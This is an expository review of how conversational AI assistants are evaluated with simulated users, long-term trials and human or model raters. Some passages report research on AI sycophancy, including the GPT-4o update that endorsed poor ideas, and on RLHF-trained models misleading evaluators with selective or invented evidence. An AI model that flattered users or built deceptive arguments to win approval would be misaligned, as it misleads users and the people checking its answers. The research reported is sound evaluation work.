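
*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* automates the search for better instructions. A program generates several personalities for each task, starting from four traits: brevity, scepticism, frustration and vagueness. A simulated user with each personality talks to the agent. The researchers reduce every conversation to 19 measurements, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. A classifier estimates how human each conversation looks, and a second score measures how well the personalities cover the range of real behaviour. A language model then rewrites the program,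 and the cycle repeats.

People who read the resulting conversations without knowing their origin judged the simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, almost twice as often as the ordinary simulators. Agents trained with the new simulators also achieved a 23% gain in task success in live tests with real people. This second result matters more to developers because it shows that the added variety was useful outside the simulation. But in customer service the simulators learned to resemble paid role-players, so they reproduce whatever is unrealistic about role-play. And a simulated patient can write exactly like a person without making the decisions a person would make.

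Other researchers keep the task the same and vary the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 806 tasks in six areas, including health and financial advice. Each simulated user has a private card that describes, for example, a patient who doesn't know medical terms or is reluctant to disclose information. In five of the areas, every version of a task starts with the same question and the same first reply, so later differences come from how the conversation develops.

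The researchers tested 20 models, and those that scored high on the tasks did not always meet their users' particular needs. Rankings also depended on the subject. MiniMax M3 had the lowest average across the five areas compared but scored highest in health, where the score reflects how much of the relevant questioning a model covered. The developer of an advice assistant would learn little from the average. The benchmark also checks whether each simulated user follows its card, but a simulated user can do so perfectly and still behave unlike real patients.

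### Synthetic answers from different groups

Evidence from surveys suggests that it is risky to use simulated users to fill gaps in a sample, for instance by adding older people or members of a minority. Pew Research Center tested digital twins, AI models that answer questions in place of particular people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

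Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models' answers were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the differences between groups disappeared from the models' answers.

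These studies concern survey answers, so they don't measure how well a model imitates a conversation. But simulating a pensioner in a chat relies on the same kind of prompt, and a developer who did this to check whether older users are safe couldn't tell in which direction the results were wrong.

### What developers can use simulated users for

Simulated users are well suited to searching for failures. If an assistant tells a simulated patient to stop taking insulin, a doctor can judge that advice even though the patient isn't real. But simulated users can't rule out failures, because an assistant that behaves well with 10,000 cooperative ones may still fail with a real person who leaves out the important symptom.

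Simulated users make it possible to test for a very broad range of behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour, using 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. A crowdsourced study on that scale would be expensive, and on Prolific it could not include minors. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the relevant tests. Because the researchers wrote scenarios to provoke particular behaviours, and no real person was there to be affected, this score describes what the assistant did and does not estimate how often users come to harm.

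Simulators can also help researchers decide which comparisons to run with people. For tests of AI agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many versions, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In a related use of AI models by social scientists, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predictions in their *Nature* study correlated strongly with the real results, according to Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology.

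Simulated users can rank conditions much as people do and still get the rates wrong. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether AI models could reproduce an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Reliance is closely related to harm, since bad advice mostly hurts people who rely on it. One model's ranking of the 15 conditions had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, but its rates of reliance were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points. The most accurate of the four larger models was wrong by 22.5 points.

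Some smaller models failed to match people's behavior where it matters most for safety, when the AI's answer began with an expression of doubt. People relied on such answers 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini relied on them 66% to 93% of the time. The models in this test are old and fairly small, so current ones may do better, but a developer would need new human data to find out.

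## What short sessions miss

The developer of the advice assistant gave each worker 20 minutes with it, enough for about eight turns at HUMAINE's pace (a median of six turns in about 15 minutes). Real users can keep one conversation going all evening and come back the next day, and four things can change over that time.

| What changes | One longer session | Repeated short sessions |
|---|---|---|
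| The assistant's conduct as a conversation lengthens | Would reveal it | Would miss it, because each new conversation starts empty |
| Its use of stored memory | Would miss it, because it has stored nothing yet | Would reveal it, if participants keep the same account with memory switched on |
| The user's trust and reliance | Would reveal the beginnings | Would reveal more, because people can act on advice and see how it turns out |
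| The wearing off of novelty | Would mostly reveal tiredness | Would reveal it, if the sessions go on for weeks |

### How assistants change over many turns

Models tend to do worse when they receive information in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on instructions taken from standard tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. The models received each instruction either all at once or from a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, a model asked how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs might learn only in a later turn that some of them melt. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six tasks when instructions came in pieces, and the models did worse even in two-turn conversations.

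The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew. One participant's good session is therefore weak evidence about how the next person with the same problem will fare. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and then relied on it when new facts arrived. The researchers think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always supplied everything the model needed. But a real person may also notice a mistake and start again.

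Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some lost only 10% to 20%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Long conversations evidently don't have to make a model worse, so a developer needs to test its own assistant instead of relying on results from another.

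Some of the decline comes early enough for a short session to catch. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, with a model judge scoring the answers out of 100. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, which would explain part of these drops. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, and every model lost more at the first follow-up than at the second. The judge in that test had no access to what the agent had looked up earlier, so some of the measured loss may not be real.

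Safety failures can take longer to appear. Cheng (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three leading models in long mental health conversations and recorded when each first overstepped the limits of safe support, usually while comforting the user. With a fixed sequence of messages, the first failure came at turn 9.21 on average, after a typical HUMAINE conversation would have ended. When the messages adapted to the model's replies, it came at turn 4.64. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe replies as users kept pursuing a harmful goal, and attributed this to the users' persistence, not to the number of turns alone.

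The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), GPT-5 played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Qwen 3 32B, an open model, while the researchers measured how far Qwen's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant character. It moved far in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, and hardly at all in coding and writing. The study measured the model's internal state, not harm, but it suggests that a long session about recipes would be a poor test of how an assistant behaves in a long session about grief.

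### OpenAI's statements on long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. OpenAI had little reason to invent this weakness, so its admission is good evidence that the problem existed.

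OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

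The company did not publish the rates behind these improvements. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the figure refers to the share of safe responses, that share was at most two thirds before the update, since 1.5 times anything higher would exceed 100%. In that case, the test must have been much harder than the one that gave 95%.

The same update addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns and can use them in a later chat. A study with one session per participant can't test this feature. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was replaced in ChatGPT less than three months later, so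 these figures describe a model that most users no longer get.

### Why more participants can't replace longer conversations

Let $q_t$ be the chance that an assistant fails at turn $t$ if it has behaved well until then. The chance of a failure by turn $T$ is

$$F(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - q_t)$$

Suppose the assistant never fails in the first 49 turns but fails in 20% of the conversations that reach turn 50. In a study that stops at turn 6, every $q_t$ is zero, so $F(6)$ is zero. The expected number of failures is therefore zero whether the study has 1,000 participants or a million. An assistant that never fails at any length would produce the same data.

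If 1% of real conversations reach turn 50, a million conversations will include 10,000 that do, and 2,000 of those will include a failure. Recruiting more people for six-turn sessions makes the estimate for those turns more precise but provides no data on turn 50. Given the evidence on long conversations, the developer can't safely assume that the failure rate stays constant after turn 6.

### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

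Measuring how an assistant changes its users takes trials that last for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each pairing a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). The 981 people who completed the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

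The differences between groups were small. Participants who used either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The expressive voice also reduced emotional dependence on the chatbot by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those free to choose their topic, but 0.06 points less dependent. All these figures adjust for chatting time. Since people talked for longer with the voice versions, the adjustment may have removed part of the effect.

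People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how long to chat, so the chatting may not have been the cause. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, and these scores predicted the final ones well. A participant who scored one point higher than another after the first week scored, on average, 0.76 points higher after the fourth. A one-week study could therefore have given a fair idea of who would be most dependent after four weeks, but not of how much the average would change over the last three.

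### Novelty fades while attachment grows

First impressions were a worse guide in the trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to bond. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults from Prolific signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them emotional or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later.

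In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any stage. Preference studies such as HUMAINE record only first impressions, so they probably overstate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant once they are used to it.

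Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended. This sadness grew in every group. It grew faster with the warm versions, though mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People with a warm version also expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship. After a single conversation, the difference in interest was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant, so a one-session study would probably have missed the effect.

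The month of warm conversations had no measurable effect on mental health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect but not serious harm to a few people. If one person in 200 became one standard deviation worse, the average would change by only 0.005 standard deviations. Emotional topics left people slightly worse off than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

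Participants could press a "Report Harm" button during every conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. People in a trial can report no harm even as they grow more attached to a chatbot that does not improve their wellbeing.

Other trials also have mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI assistants with a control group who gave them up for only one day, and found that giving them up reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. These results don't contradict each other, because that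 trial removed assistants people already used, while the others added a few minutes a day with an assigned chatbot.

### Advice, flattery and memory

The most relevant trial for an advice assistant is reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The sycophantic version readily affirmed whatever the user thought. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

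Participants usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so a shorter trial would have found it too. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life (5.51 points against 5.70). The researchers found no significant effect on time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, or intellectual humility. Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only session rating that rose over the sessions, while mood and certainty stayed level or fell slightly.

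A short preference test would have favoured the sycophantic version. When 500 other people tried all three versions for three turns each, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Ibrahim's assistants forgot each conversation when it ended. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a Google DeepMind chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and neither for the third. From day to day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but these increases were about the same in all three groups. Memory also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions from the AI in a test at the end. In Kirk's trials, memory had no effect on wellbeing or on how much people liked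 the model, although it made the model seem slightly more like a friend.

A one-day version of the DeepMind study would have been misleading. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest in the group with survey profiles, and the gap narrowed. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on during the first day, so that group's low initial willingness may have come from the chatbot's instructions to personalise.

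None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, and some used models that were already old. Ibrahim's team ran its experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A clean comparison requires using the same model for weeks, but most users may have moved on to another one by the time the results are ready.

### How small risks add up

If each session carries a probability $p$ of some harm and the sessions are independent, the share of people harmed at least once in $n$ sessions is

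$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a problem has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each session, the chance that a user encounters it at least once in 100 sessions is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. Someone who uses an assistant twice a week reaches 100 sessions within a year. A study with one session per person would measure only the 0.1% risk and could easily miss the problem entirely, as a later section explains.

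If each session carried an independent 0.1% risk of harm, about 9.5% of people would be harmed within 100 sessions, but real sessions are unlikely to be independent. If all the risk fell on 1% of users, who each faced a 10% chance of harm per session, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but only 1% of people would be harmed after 100 sessions because the harm would keep happening to the same people. If the risk instead started at 0.1% for everyone and grew by 0.01 percentage points with each session as people came to trust the assistant, about 45% would be harmed by the hundredth session. A researcher who saw only each person's first session would measure the same 0.1% average risk in all three cases.

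### How drop-out can hide harm

Longer trials lose more people, though the amount varies greatly.

| Trial | Length | People at the start | Share who did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 2,539 | 61% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,996 | 9% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,400 | 16% with an AI, 10% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 | 10% |

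Fang's study probably lost some participants because its rules were strict. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session, whereas Kirk's participants could miss one session a week.

Dropout can bias estimates of harm. Suppose an assistant leaves 50 of 1,000 participants distressed, and 60% of those 50 quit before the final survey, compared with 10% of everyone else. The survey reaches 20 distressed people and 855 others, so the measured rate is 2.3% when the true rate is 5%. Dropout can also make dependence look more common than it is, because people who become attached to a chatbot are more likely to stay until the end than those who find it dull. In a six-week study of exercise coaching, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), nine of the 18 people who dropped out had used the version without empathy, and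 three had used the most empathetic one.

Drop-out could also look like fading novelty. If people who disliked Kirk's cold versions had left, the average rating of those versions would have risen without anyone changing their mind. This is unlikely to explain the result, because few people left and the drop-out rate did not differ between versions. But equal rates do not fully rule it out, since people might leave one version because they were upset and another because they were bored.

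When drop-out rates differ between groups, researchers can use Lee bounds to calculate how much the missing people might matter. They remove people from the group that kept more of its participants until both groups have kept the same share. They do this twice, once removing the people with the best results and once removing those with the worst, and check whether the conclusion holds both times. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 86% of the treatment group finished, compared with 74% of the control group, so this would mean removing about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the treatment group. The method assumes that being in one group rather than the other doesn't make some people stay and others leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) applied the method after uneven drop-out in two of its four experiments, and the AI's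 advantage remained.

Lee bounds are for comparing groups, but dropouts matter even more when estimating how often an assistant does harm. If 2% of the 1,820 people who finished Kirk's trial had reported some harm, the rate among everyone who started could have been anywhere from 1.8% to 10.6%, depending on how many of the dropouts were harmed. The same 2% among the 981 people who finished Fang's trial would give a range of 0.8% to 62%.

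## What participants can and cannot judge

The developer of the advice assistant ended each session by asking the worker whether the conversation had harmed them. Even a worker who resembles real users, has a real problem and reads every reply can only answer from what they know at that moment. They can say whether a reply was clear, whether it upset them and whether they intend to follow it, but usually not whether a recommended dose was right, since people who know the right dose rarely ask.

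### Rating formats and how they disagree

Researchers can ask participants to rate one assistant or choose between two, either after each turn or once at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared these formats in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, using BlenderBot, a now obsolete Facebook chatbot. Crowd workers each played a character and chatted for six turns.

In one format, a worker saw two replies at every turn, one from each model, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. In another, a worker read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. In the single-model formats, a worker talked to one model, marked each reply as good or not, and scored the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

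The table shows how often the standard BlenderBot beat three variants when the question was which one workers would prefer for a long conversation.

| Standard BlenderBot against | Choice at each turn | Choice between whole conversations | One model, marked at each turn | One model, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
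| A model with no special training in dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

When participants were asked which model sounded more human, the result of the last comparison ranged from 93% in one format to 54% in another. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading a whole transcript. Differences in length stand out when two replies appear side by side.

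No format was best in all three comparisons. The researchers expected the standard model to win, so they treated a higher win rate for that model as a sign of a more sensitive format. That is a reasonable way to judge how well a format tells models apart, but a format that exaggerates people's liking for long replies would also look sensitive.

A claim about how often one assistant does harm needs a single-model format, but scores in these formats depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, perhaps because different workers were online. The team therefore had to test all four models at the same time. The developer of the advice assistant tested only one model, so would not notice such a shift. Final scores also reflected the later turns more than the earlier ones. A participant might remember a warm goodbye in the last turn better than bad advice in the second.

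Having participants choose a reply at every turn causes a different problem for safety studies. If a participant rejects a flattering reply, the conversation continues without it, and the researcher never sees how the flattery would have affected the rest of the conversation.

### How much of the conversation a rater sees

Developers often have other people label the transcripts, and the labels depend on how much of the conversation those people see. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Some workers saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part of it and some saw all of it.

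Workers who saw no conversation history judged more replies to be relevant and useful, probably because they had no evidence to the contrary. Only 15% of the replies got the same usefulness label with no history as with the full history. Random choice among the three labels would have matched about a third of the time, so the history must have shifted the labels and not just made them noisier. The 15% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 40 replies.

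Participants in a live conversation have seen all of it, but they lack other information, such as what a doctor would have said or how the assistant's advice will turn out. If people tend to approve of a reply when they know nothing against it, participants will rate bad advice too generously.

### Why most safety comparisons end in a tie

HUMAINE's 65% tie rate on "trust, ethics and safety", against 10% for the overall winner, could mean that the models were equally safe or that they differed in ways participants couldn't detect. Let $d$ be the share of conversations in which one model's replies really were safer than the other's, and $q$ the chance that a participant notices. If participants declare a tie whenever they notice no difference, the tie rate is

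$$T = 1 - d\,q$$

A tie rate of 65% means that $dq$ is 0.35. The models could have differed in 35% of conversations, with participants noticing every time, or in every conversation, with participants noticing 35% of the time. The votes can't show which is closer to the truth. A researcher could estimate $q$ by including an assistant known to behave unsafely, as a later section explains.

A low $d$ wouldn't prove that the models are equally safe either, because two models can differ greatly in how safely they answer questions about medication and still give equally harmless answers about football. Petrova and colleagues lean towards this explanation and recommend scenarios about sensitive subjects or high-stakes advice.

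An AI model that classified HUMAINE's transcripts put 12.9% of them under health and medicine. The data are public, so a researcher could check whether participants declared fewer ties on safety in these conversations than in those about sport. Doctors could then read the tied conversations and judge whether the advice was equally good.

The question may also have produced ties because it covered reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together. A participant who found model A more transparent and model B safer might reasonably have called it a tie.

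The votes that picked a winner are also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all four qualities and overall. It may have been the best on all four, or participants who liked it may have assumed it was safer too.

### Confident answers

People's general impression of a text affects how they judge its specific qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had Prolific workers mark errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As an attention check, they included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. Workers rated these texts lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the workers were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in these texts, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text's facts wrong.

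Other workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Harmfulness had no measurable effect because workers found fewer than 1% of the texts harmful. An average quality score can therefore be almost useless for detecting a rare harm, even if every rater would have penalised it.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative texts. They gave the cautious texts the lowest quality scores and thought these contained more factual errors than ordinary texts, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious models also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, which probably explains part of their low quality scores. The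 refusals don't explain the misjudged errors, because the researchers left them out of that comparison. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their error checks were not independent.

For the advice assistant, this suggests that a confident wrong answer about a drug could get a higher rating than a careful answer that sends the person to a pharmacist. Hosking's workers rated finished texts on subjects that didn't affect them. People with a real medical question might check more carefully, but they might also be more eager for a definite answer.

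### Training that makes errors more convincing

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model predicts people will like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to spot. They hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long stories. Each evaluator had access to the story and was given three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.

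Evaluators accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with RLHF and 65% afterwards, although its accuracy had barely changed. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to check each computer program, and the share of faulty programs they approved rose by 18 percentage points after RLHF.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) attributes much of this to faults in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and also switched to a newer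 model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

The critics are probably right that the experiment shows little about ordinary RLHF. But they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and their objection concerns how the model became persuasive, not whether people believed it. Wen's evaluators knew that an answer might be wrong, had the story in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. They still accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers. They had only three minutes, which is too short to read such a story properly, and would surely have done better with more time. A participant asking about their own headache may have plenty of time, but has no text that contains the right answer and no particular reason to suspect an error.

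### Flattering answers

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is especially hard to detect through ratings because users find it pleasant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

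The researchers then recruited 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. In half of the conditions the model was sycophantic, readily endorsing what people had done about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it was not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model were 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

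Participants discussed real problems in live conversations rather than role-playing, and they still preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise. A simple preference test would have selected that model. It is less certain whether the model harmed them, because the researchers measured intentions rather than actual apologies and deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, in which some participants may have been in the right. An independent judge would have needed the other person's account, which the assistant also lacked.

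On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that its standard tests had produced good results and that the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thought had probably weakened its safeguards against sycophancy.

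The users in that test were real users with their own questions, and nobody was paying them to finish quickly. Better recruitment, attention checks and more realistic tasks would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Users were able to see the problem, and many complained about it and posted examples within days of the release. People can recognise flattery when they look for it or see it repeatedly, but they can say which answer they like better without checking for it.

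### What agreement between raters shows

When several people rate the same conversations, researchers usually report how well they agree. Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were distributed at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For numerical scores, larger gaps between ratings count as more disagreement.

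The correction matters most when harm is rare. If two raters read the same 100 conversations and each calls five harmful, but only two of the five are the same, the raters agree on 94 conversations. Since nearly all the labels are "harmless", chance alone would produce disagreement on only about 9.5% of conversations. Alpha is therefore about $1 - 0.06/0.095$, or 0.37, despite 94% agreement.

#### High agreement without validity

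Raters can agree because they make the same mistake or follow the same arbitrary rule. In Siro's film study, for example, workers who saw none of the earlier conversation agreed with one another about usefulness slightly more than workers who saw all of it (0.64 against 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between pairs of raters).

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly with a procedure called LEAP. Six pairs of researchers received the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The two researchers in each pair labelled chatbot replies separately, discussed their disagreements in recorded calls and wrote guidelines for other raters. Two of the pairs relabelled the same replies until their average kappa reached 0.7, which many researchers in the field consider sufficient.

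Both pairs reached that level, but agreement was lower between the pairs than within them. The recordings showed that this was because they had interpreted the criteria differently. One pair had decided that "information content" meant how specific a reply was, while the other had counted sentences and checked whether the facts were correct. The pairs also disagreed about whether an inappropriate reply could still be humanlike.

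Mechanical Turk workers then labelled 400 replies using guidelines from two of the researcher pairs. On humanlikeness, the kappa was 0.19 among workers who used one pair's guidelines and 0.30 among those who used the other's, but only 0.09 between the two groups. Agreement fell less between the groups on appropriateness, which all the pairs understood in much the same way. The researcher pairs were all co-authors of the study and only two pairs used the full procedure, so the study's exact numbers matter less than the recorded reasons for disagreement.

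"Harmful advice" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "humanlike". One developer might train raters to count only medical errors, while another might also count advice that puts people off seeing a doctor. Both could report an alpha of 0.8 but different rates of harm for the same assistant. Readers need each developer's rating guidelines as well as the alpha to interpret either rate.

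#### Low agreement without error

Raters can disagree because they are careless or the instructions are vague, but they can also understand the question and disagree because they have different values. In the DICES data discussed earlier, Black raters were twice as likely as white raters to call a reply about a lynching tree unsafe. Removing that disagreement would have meant overruling one of the groups. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also points out that disagreement on subjective questions can be informative.

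Researchers can test whether raters disagree because of values or carelessness by asking the same people to rate some conversations again a few weeks later. Careless raters will often contradict their earlier ratings, while people with settled values will mostly repeat theirs and go on disagreeing with others. On a factual question, such as whether the assistant stated the correct dose, values matter little, and disagreement means that some raters are wrong.

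### Model judges

If participants can't recognise harm, a developer might have a model judge read the transcripts instead. *HumanAgencyBench* offers some support for this. Its model judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' average better than individual workers did (an alpha of 0.583 against 0.320), and the researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected its disagreements with the workers.

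The comparison flatters the model somewhat, because one person's score contains a lot of random error and a fairer rival would be a panel. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Treat each worker's score as a view that all workers share plus an independent error, and let $s$ be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the shared view. For one worker against the average of $k$ others, alpha is then approximately

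$$\alpha \approx \frac{2}{2 + s + s/k}$$

Each reply had 5.2 assessments on average, so $k$ is 4.2, and an alpha of 0.32 implies that $s$ is about 3.4. Two separate panels of that size would agree at about $1/(1 + s/5.2)$, or 0.60. The model was therefore about as close to the workers' average as a second panel of five workers would have been. It is a cheap replacement for such a panel, at least for checking single replies against a detailed list of faults. This agreement doesn't show that either the panel or the model was right.

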